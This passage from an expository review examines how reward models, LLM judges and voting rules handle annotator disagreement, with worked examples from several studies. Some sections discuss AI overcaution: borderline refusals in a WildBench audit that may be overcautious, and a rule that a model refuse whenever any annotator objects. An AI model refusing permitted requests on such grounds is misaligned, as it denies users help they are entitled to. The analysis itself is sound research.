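Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that these predictions match the shares of annotators who gave each answer as closely as possible. To find divided pairs, the researchers calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a weight tuned on separate data. A lower result suggests more division. With λ = 1, the result in the example is −2.3 for the wide spread and −0.2 for the narrow one.

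Another model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if it predicts that scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

They compared these models with the earlier one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which also predicts a spread but learns only from which response won, ignoring ties and preference strength. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices and its AUROC for detecting divided pairs, which have significant preferences on both sides. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is chance.

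| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, all answers | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

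Predicting the spread reduced accuracy little or not at all, as long as the model learned from ties and from the strength of preferences. The accuracies look low partly because the researchers compared predictions with every annotator's answer. If people split 60–40 on a pair, even a model that picks the more popular response matches only 60 percent of the answers.

An AUROC of 0.65 is too low for deciding how to treat individual pairs. About 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, or 150 in 1,000, have significant preferences on both sides. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for divided and other pairs, a threshold that catches 75 of the 150 divided pairs will miss the other 75 and flag about 250 pairs that aren't divided. Fewer than one in four flagged pairs would be divided, so personalizing every flagged pair would mostly respond to divisions that don't exist. A developer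 could reasonably use the detector to choose where to collect more labels, since divided pairs would be about 50 percent more common among the flagged pairs than in a random selection.

Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because chance partly determines which pairs a small panel splits on. Even a model that predicted the whole population's preferences exactly would therefore score below 1.

### Why the spread needs an anchor

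Winners alone provide little information about the spread. In a model with a mean and a spread for each response, the probability that A wins a forced choice is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. In the wide-spread example, this is Φ(0.5/2), or 60 percent. Dividing the means and standard deviations by ten also gives 60 percent, but the first set of numbers describes people with strong opposing opinions and the second describes people who barely distinguish the responses.

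Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, never changes the predicted choices. Using the same multiplier for every prompt doesn't affect which response has the largest spread. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could also differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. Spreads for different prompts therefore aren't comparable, although a search for divided pairs has to compare them.

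The categories in Zhang and colleagues' model help with this because they set a fixed scale. If we divide the example's numbers by ten, the model predicts 98 percent ties, which would not match the annotators' answers.

Fang and colleagues instead add anchors, which are labels for single responses. Each label places a response below a low threshold τ₁, between τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, or above τ₂, roughly "bad", "normal" and "good". If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the shares above each threshold, then

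σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 69 percent of people place a response above the lower threshold and 31 percent above the upper one. These shares correspond to z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so σ = 2/1 = 2 and μ = −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the shares are 98 and 2 percent, z₁ is about 2 and z₂ about −2, so μ is still 0 but σ is about 0.5. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, μ and σ.

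This derivation requires anchors that reflect how different people would rate the response. In the experiments with language models, the anchors came from another reward model or from one of two AI judges. An AI judge scored each response on six criteria, such as factual correctness and clarity, and the researchers combined these scores into a weighted total. They then set the thresholds so that a quarter of responses fell below the lower one and a quarter above the upper one. Each response received only one verdict, from one source. The spread a model learns from such labels partly measures how hard the verdict is to predict from the text, which isn't the same as how much people differ.

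The anchored models were usually more accurate. The table shows results for reward models trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human preferences. The reward models are based on language models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | RewardBench, 1B | PPE, 1B | RewardBench, 8B | PPE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
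| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 44.7% | 55.6% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean and spread | 48.1% | 56.8% | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread with anchors | 55.6–67.0% | 55.7–56.8% | 80.7–83.1% | 60.5–61.3% |

The gains are large on RewardBench and small or absent on human preferences. The anchors may have helped mainly by passing on the knowledge of the models that produced them, which scored between 82 and 93 percent on RewardBench. The paper doesn't include a single-score model trained with the same anchors, which would be a useful comparison. But copying can't explain all of the gain, because the larger model trained with anchors from the weakest source scored 83.1 percent, slightly more than the source's 81.7.

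The experiments also provide little evidence about divided pairs. Fang and colleagues removed every pair on which annotators were evenly split, and they don't report how well the spread identifies disagreement. They did test using the spread to select responses, scoring each response by its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the multiple is 1, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.5. Choosing responses this way gave better results, as measured by a third reward model. Penalizing the spread makes sense if it reflects uncertainty in the model's estimates, but if it reflects real differences between people, the rule replaces responses that some people love and others dislike with ones that nobody minds.

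A bell curve also has only one peak. If half the population would rate a response 9 and the other half would rate it 1, a bell curve centered on 5 misrepresents everyone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by predicting a separate probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The paper argues that this lets the model capture disagreement, but doesn't test it. The training data record only one winner per pair, and the training method keeps pushing probability towards 9 for the winner and towards 1 for the loser. Adding "good", "normal" and "bad" labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. However, this measures confidence in the correct quality label, not how well the model predicts how people's ratings are split.

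### Fine-tuning on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly on ratings from different groups, without a reward model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, many of them offensive. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on five-point scales. An average of about three people rated each response, and raters disagreed on 85 percent of the responses.

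The groups used the scales differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 percent higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44 percent higher than White participants'.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimization. Models trained on liberals' ratings produced emotionally aware responses 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

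These differences show that the choice of raters can change a model's behavior, but not that each model represents its group. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored all the outputs for toxicity and emotional awareness, including the lower emotional awareness scores for the models trained on Black participants' ratings. Black participants might well disagree with those scores, since they had rated the original responses differently from White participants. Researchers could test whether the models represent their groups by having new people from each group rate the outputs of both models.

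People within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. All seven models learned from the same participants, so the consistent results across models don't show that another sample of women or conservatives would have the same effect. Training on randomly formed groups would have helped show how large a difference arises by chance.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement in the toxicity ratings:

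| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than a majority vote did, and the paper concludes that what looks like noise between annotators may be an essential safety signal. But averaging, which also merges the ratings, did almost as well as keeping them all, and the difference was not significant. Majority voting probably did poorly more because of the five-point scale than because it merges ratings. When three people choose from five ratings, often no rating is the most common, and the method then picks one at random. If the ratings are 1, 3 and 5, for example, the vote could return any of them, whereas the average is always 3. This randomness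 would explain why the majority vote did little better than using one person's rating.

The amount of data differed too. Keeping every rating gave about 5,500 of them, while requiring unanimity left only about 260 responses, and this smallest dataset had by far the smallest effect.

Even without these problems, lower toxicity wouldn't show that a model has preserved disagreement. Someone who considers blunt language harmless loses something if the model becomes as polite as the strictest raters want. Researchers would have to compare the models with the raters' judgments to find out which training data represents raters best.

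### What a soft label leaves out

The models that predict a spread learn from the shares of annotators who gave each answer, but quite different sets of answers can produce the same shares. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* gives an example with three annotators, who can assign more than one emotion to a passage:

| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Fear | Anticipation |
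|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear | Fear | Anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | Left blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, one person sees anticipation as well as fear, while in the second, someone sees it instead of fear. The third row gives the same shares only if we count a blank as "no emotion". If we leave the blank out, the shares are 100 and 50 percent. According to the same study, an average intensity rating hides a similar difference, because a moderate average can mean that people agree the emotion is moderate or that some see a strong emotion and others see none.

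Preference labels lose information in the same way. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response. A panel with three votes for A and one for B gets a soft label of 0.75. A panel with two votes for A and two ties gets the same label, although nobody on it prefers B.

For personalization, the most important information that soft labels leave out is who gave which answer. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer warm responses to blunt ones, and 60 percent prefer short responses to long ones. The share who prefer both warm and short responses could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. Soft labels on any number of warm–blunt and short–long pairs wouldn't narrow that range, but annotator-level labels would if the same people judged both kinds of pair. Soft labels are therefore enough to predict how a population will split on a question, but not to learn which preferences the same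 people tend to share.

### Uses of a pluralistic label at deployment

A finished model still has to answer the user. Earlier work on pluralistic alignment, which Ali and colleagues summarize, proposes offering several reasonable responses, adopting a particular perspective on request, or matching the distribution of views in a population. Zhang and colleagues also discuss models that ask for clarification or follow a fixed policy. For the user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, these options might look like this:

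| Use | Reply | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| Present several views | Reassurance, followed by a strict plan | Which answers a substantial share of people want |
| Adapt to the user | Warm or blunt, depending on the user | Annotator-level or group labels, and some knowledge of the user |
| Match the population | Warm in 60% of conversations, blunt in 40% | Accurate shares |
| Ask | "Would you like encouragement or a plan?" | What people disagree about |
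| Follow a fixed policy | Always warm when the user is distressed | A rule that someone has chosen |

Presenting several views works well for questions with several defensible answers, but it makes responses longer, which would annoy people who wanted short ones. It also fails when the model must choose between two actions, such as carrying out a risky request or refusing it.

Matching the population makes sense for simulating a survey, or when a user asks for many different ideas. It is a poor way to answer a user who wants one response. If 60 percent of users want a warm tone and the model uses one at random 60 percent of the time, users get the tone they want 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the model were always warm, they would get it 60 percent of the time. Adapting to the user could do better than either, but only if the model can tell which tone each user wants.

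A model that asks the user a question doesn't have to guess, but it adds a step for the user. The model also has to recognize when to ask. If it relied on a detector as weak as the current ones, it would ask many users about differences that hardly anyone cares about and miss many that matter.

A fixed policy doesn't need a prediction for each user, but it still depends on how the developer collected the labels. Zhang and colleagues mention a rule that the model should refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. If 5 percent of people object to a response, a panel of four will include at least one of them 19 percent of the time, and a panel of 100 will do so more than 99 percent of the time. Because the rule becomes stricter as the developer adds annotators, a better rule would require a minimum share of them to object before the model refuses.

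### Tests that expect a winner

Developers often test chatbots by having another language model compare their responses. Zhang and colleagues checked how often one widely used judging prompt leads the judge to name a winner instead of a tie:

| Annotators' answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
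| Divided, with strong opinions on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was as decisive about pairs that divided annotators as about pairs they agreed on, except for a modest drop on HelpSteer2. The researchers argue that an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties. That is right for an even split, but if three out of four people prefer one response, both a tie and a decisive verdict are misleading. A judge could avoid both mistakes by predicting the percentage of people who would choose each response.

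Naming a winner is especially harmful if the judge always favors the same kind of response. On pairs that divided annotators, when one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent. When both refused, responses that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 percent of the time and lost 12 percent, while those that clearly stated an inability to comply won 22 percent and lost 71 percent. In a separate test with unclear prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

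To see whether this affects a real benchmark, Zhang and colleagues examined WildBench, which uses prompts from real users. They ran their model of the five helpfulness scores on responses from the five highest-ranked language models and averaged the results to estimate how divisive each prompt was. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest estimates, about 5 percent of the benchmark. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another 8 prompts were unclear. A model asked for clarification on 6 of these and lost on 5 of those 6.

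A model that refuses borderline requests or asks what the user means will therefore score lower on these prompts, even if many people prefer that behavior. The audit didn't measure how many do, because no panel judged the WildBench responses. Almost everyone might consider some of the refusals overcautious. Reading 50 randomly chosen prompts as well would have shown whether the detector finds such cases more often than chance.

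Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. This prevents the judge from penalizing a legitimate policy, but the benchmark can no longer measure how models handle disagreement. Developers could instead keep these prompts in a separate test and compare a model's predictions with the share of people who chose each response.

The measure matters as much as the prompts. If people split 60–40 in favor of A, a reward model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.95 are equally accurate, because both pick A. But their average losses, under the logarithmic loss used in training, are 0.67 and 1.23. The measure can also change which kind of label seems better. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* describes earlier experiments in which models trained on single labels could do better at choosing the right emotions, while models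 trained on soft labels gave probabilities closer to the spread of human answers.

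## Whether a real division should still be merged

Suppose a developer has the same people judge the warm and the blunt response twice and finds that the 60–40 split is a stable difference in taste. The developer then knows that a majority label would discard the minority's preference. Whether that is wrong depends on why the developer asked these people for their judgments, and no further test of the data can settle it.

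### Three reasons to ask an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can then overrule any answer they think is wrong. They can provide evidence about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or about what a community believes, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. Or they can hold authority, as members of a legislature do, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers still disagree with it. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority. It takes a random or representative sample of the population, and a developer who has agreed to follow the sample's decisions.

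| Role | Whom to recruit | Is agreement a sign of quality? | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, especially agreement with the designers | Yes |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Usually |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | No | No, keep the shares |
| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | No | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the default |

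Whether to merge a real division depends on what the developer wants to find out. If there is a single standard, two annotators who give opposite answers can't both be right, so agreement is some evidence of quality. If the aim is to learn how a community is divided, removing dissenters makes the estimate worse. Test-retest consistency, which means giving the same answer when asked again, is a good sign in either case. Someone who answers at random does badly as an assistant, a witness or a representative.

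Coyne suggests that a binary label is usually enough for designers' judgments and for facts. Even then, training on the individual labels avoids the overconfidence that Cheng and colleagues found with merged labels.

Projects can also mix the roles in ways that defeat their purpose. As Coyne points out, the InstructGPT team wrote openly that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it favored annotators who agreed with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. That selection method is consistent with the team's stated aim. But it would make no sense for a company to recruit a representative sample and then dismiss the members who disagree with its staff. If the company also advertised the result as the public's choice, it would be shifting responsibility for its own decisions.

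### One harmfulness label in every role

Suppose 100 annotators judge whether the blunt response is harmful to a panicking user. Forty say yes, sixty say no, and all of them would give the same answer if asked again.

If the annotators stand in for the designers, the developer should choose the label that fits company policy. If the policy allows blunt advice unless the user is in danger, the correct label is "not harmful" and the 40 have misapplied the policy, whereas under a stricter policy the 60 would be wrong. The vote is useful only as a sign that the guidelines are unclear.

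If the question is whether blunt advice makes panic worse, psychologists who treat panic can answer it better than a random sample of people, and an experiment would be better still. The developer should merge the psychologists' answers, because the effect of the advice is a matter of fact. A stable 60–40 split among untrained annotators may show only which response they would rather receive themselves.

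If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the label is 0.4. To measure this, the developer should ask a representative sample for their own views rather than their estimate of other people's. Coyne gives "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" as an example of a question about other people's views. If 100 well-informed annotators were asked the equivalent question about harm, they would all correctly answer no, and the data would not show the 40 percent who see harm.

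If the annotators have the authority to decide, the developer asks them whether the system should be allowed to respond this way. Under majority rule, the 60 annotators who say yes outvote the 40 who say no, and the developer allows the response even if it agrees with the 40. If permission required a two-thirds majority, the panel would forbid the response.

The same people could therefore produce "not harmful", "harmful", 0.4 or "allowed". Annotators who are told only to choose the less harmful response have to guess which question to answer. Coyne suspects such instructions partly explain the low agreement in many datasets.

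Coyne mainly advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of handling disagreement. Experts could check facts, a representative sample could report what it finds offensive, and a panel with authority could decide whether the model takes sides in political controversies. Coyne would leave tone largely to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. On this view, a company may make its chatbot warm or blunt even though the public is truly divided on which is better. That is easier to accept for everyday requests than when a user is in distress and the tone may affect whether they seek help.

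Splitting the task costs more, and the developer must decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that training on a single overall preference also weighs the dimensions against each other, just less visibly.

### Reasons to keep the disagreement

Most people who argue for keeping disagreement say it will improve the model. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that disagreement is also valuable in itself (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). Preference datasets record human values, and the variety of those values is part of what a model should be aligned to. On this view, a developer should preserve disagreement even if no benchmark score improves.

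The argument covers only legitimate variation, not misclicks or misread instructions. It also doesn't establish how much accuracy, safety or money a developer should give up to preserve that variation. Xu, Santosh and Plank mostly ask developers to recruit annotators who reflect the target population, collect several kinds of feedback and publish each annotator's labels. They accept that some systems must reach one decision, and suggest doing as courts do, which is to issue a binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

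Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give a more practical reason in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They argue that disagreement can improve knowledge even on objective questions, because a dissenter may know something that the others don't. For example, one annotator may recognize a coded insult that four others have never heard. A majority vote discards that knowledge, and an average dilutes it. They add that only relevant disagreement has this benefit, and that belonging to a marginalized group doesn't guarantee relevant knowledge. They recommend that people exchange their reasons as well as their judgments. This argument supports hearing the minority before deciding, but it doesn't always support keeping two labels afterwards, because the other four annotators may change their answers once someone has explained the insult.

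Some questions have several valid answers. "Malaysia's independence" can mean the independence of the Federation of Malaya in 1957, or the formation of Malaysia in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that choosing a single winning label can erase a valid historical or cultural point of view.

One study tested how often people find several answers acceptable, using prompts based on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three participants, drawn from a group of twenty Malaysians of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, judged the responses to each prompt. They could accept as many responses as they liked and gave a short reason for each judgment. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were acceptable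 to two or more of the three participants. For one prompt about a village proverb, all three accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

These numbers show that many questions have several acceptable answers, but not that Malaysians are divided about them. Participants accepted the three responses 66, 69 and 60 percent of the time. If they had decided at random with those probabilities, about 81 percent of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. In 70 percent of cases, the same person accepted more than one response, so the responses didn't usually appeal to different groups of people.

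The result offers some support for merging. If most people accept the winning response, a model that always gives it will satisfy them. The damage comes from forced choices, which teach a reward model that the losing response is worse. Enough of them could make the model stop mentioning 1963. Asking annotators whether each response is acceptable avoids this. The best reply about independence is probably a single reply that explains both dates.

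A survey that Chua and colleagues cite is a better example of a real division. In 2024, young Malaysians split 49 to 48 percent between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and treating all races and religions equally. Among Malays, 73 percent supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A majority label would record support for the privileges as the country's answer because of a one-point lead. Muhumuza and colleagues object that such labels present a value judgment as a fact. They suspect that reward models have this problem too, but their evidence comes from a single dataset on hate speech.

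### Reasons to merge it

Merging is easiest to justify on questions of fact. If 30 percent of annotators persistently believe the wrong dose of a medicine is correct, a model shouldn't recommend that dose to 30 percent of users, or to the users who would prefer that answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher could reply that the minority may be right, which is a reason to consult better evidence. Even so, the model should settle on one dose.

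Other decisions need a single policy because they affect people besides the user. If annotators disagree about whether a model should explain how to build a weapon, a personalized model would give the instructions to the people who want them. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a pluralistic system need not support every preference, but researchers should report what they have ruled out, who set the limit, and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. The majority's policy also isn't necessarily the right one. A developer might reasonably refuse requests that 20 percent of people consider dangerous, but can do so only if the dataset still records what share of annotators gave each answer.

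Designers may also have reason to exclude a view that people sincerely hold. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and that a legitimate procedure doesn't guarantee good norms. This supports excluding some views, but majority labels are a poor way to do it because a vote excludes whatever is unpopular. If 60 percent of annotators preferred a racist joke, merging their labels by majority vote would discard the objections and mark the joke as preferred. A written rule against such jokes would exclude it regardless of the vote, and critics could examine the rule.

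The democratic argument is that people who lose a fair vote have reason to accept the result. Coyne notes that this is more convincing when there are many votes on different issues, so that everyone wins some of them. That depends on how the disagreements are related. Suppose each of 100 preference pairs splits people 60–40. If the splits are unrelated, each person wins about 60 times, but if the same 60 percent always vote together, everyone else loses all 100 votes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that the model may be fundamentally unsuitable, not just slightly worse, for users whose preferences consistently differ from the majority's. A developer needs annotator-level labels to tell whether the same people keep losing.

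Few annotation projects could claim democratic legitimacy anyway. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* observes that, in practice, aligning a model to aggregate preferences means aligning it to the preferences of whichever annotators the budget happened to cover.

### Three psychiatrists

Facts, safety and values are hard to separate in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After spending 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practicing together, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including correctness, empathy, potential harm and boundaries. The boundaries criterion covered how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and recommended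 professional help.

Even so, agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor.

On boundaries, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C explained giving high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

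The two psychiatrists' scores of 4 and 2 average to 3. In the study's rubric, a 3 means that the response has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. A developer who treated 3 as the correct score would be teaching the model a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

If the developer only uses the scores to rank responses, however, averaging gives C little influence. C gave almost every response the same score, so including C lowers nearly all the averages by a similar amount and rarely changes their order. The ranking on boundaries would look like a compromise among three experts but mostly reflect the other two experts' scores.

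Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have coherent but incompatible approaches. A puts safety first, B wants users to stay engaged and seek help, and C emphasizes cultural context. The evidence for this conclusion is strong for boundaries but weaker overall. None of the psychiatrists rated the same response twice, so response noise could explain some of the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues also cite C's high scores for potential harm as a sign that C saw more danger than the others, but a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least.

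Experts with different standards may still approve of the same response. A response that recommends professional help and mentions that it comes from an AI could satisfy both A and C. B worries about responses so cold or generic that the user closes the chat, and might object if mentioning the AI had that effect. A trial could test for that effect better than a fourth psychiatrist could judge it. Deciding how many lost users to accept in order to prevent misplaced trust is a value judgment, and patients arguably have as much standing to make it as psychiatrists.

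Jafari and colleagues recommend checking agreement on each criterion before deciding whether to merge, which is similar to how Coyne would split the task. They also suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating, and sending the most disputed cases to human review. A service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose.

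### Choosing a voting rule

A developer who decides to merge still has to choose how. With two responses, the usual voting rules all pick the majority's choice. With three or more, they can disagree, and a reward model has to rank many possible responses to the same prompt. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

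| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In direct contests, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked-pairs rule breaks this cycle by ignoring A's win over B, the narrowest of the three, so B wins.

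These conflicts come from a general limit on combining rankings, not from bad design of the three rules. A rule for combining rankings of three or more options should reasonably do four things: work for any set of preferences, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the only rules that do all four copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which learn continuous scores, but they also have to trade some people's preferences against others'.

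Training a reward model applies a voting rule, even if the developer didn't choose one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Bradley-Terry model trained on individual labels ranks responses by the Borda rule, if it has unlimited data and can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Training on majority labels instead leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats by a majority.

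To see the difference, suppose there is also a mixed response that reassures the panicking user and then gives a plan. From best to worst, 60 percent of people rank the responses warm, mixed, blunt, and the other 40 percent rank them mixed, blunt, warm.

| Response | Average share of votes against the other two | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 60% | 2 |
| Mixed | 70% | 1 |
| Blunt | 20% | 0 |

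The mixed response scores highest with individual labels because nobody ranks it last, but the warm response scores highest with majority labels, although 40 percent of people like it least. Merging the labels for each pair can therefore change which response the model learns to give, even if the developer never intended to personalize the model.

Individual labels don't remove the need for judgment. As Halpern and colleagues note, the Borda rule favors responses that are broadly acceptable, and critics object that this rewards blandness. The result can also depend on which responses the dataset contains. Suppose it contains four nearly identical warm responses, and people choose among them at random. Each warm response then wins 54 percent of its comparisons on average and the mixed one only 52 percent, so the warm responses now rank first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

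Other rules protect minorities more directly. A max-min rule chooses the option that is best for the worst-served group, but this can let 2 percent of people overrule the rest. Conitzer and colleagues discuss rules that select several answers, which a model could list in one reply. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes proportional rules, which should let a group with 40 percent of the people influence at least 40 percent of the decisions. That would help the minority that lost all 100 votes, but someone would have to choose which decisions it gets.

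Counting everyone equally is itself a choice, and Bachmann and colleagues question whether it is always appropriate, since an AI system may affect some people much more than others. In the college admissions example, a developer could give extra weight to the votes of students who need the Pell Grant, but can't determine from the votes how much extra weight to give.
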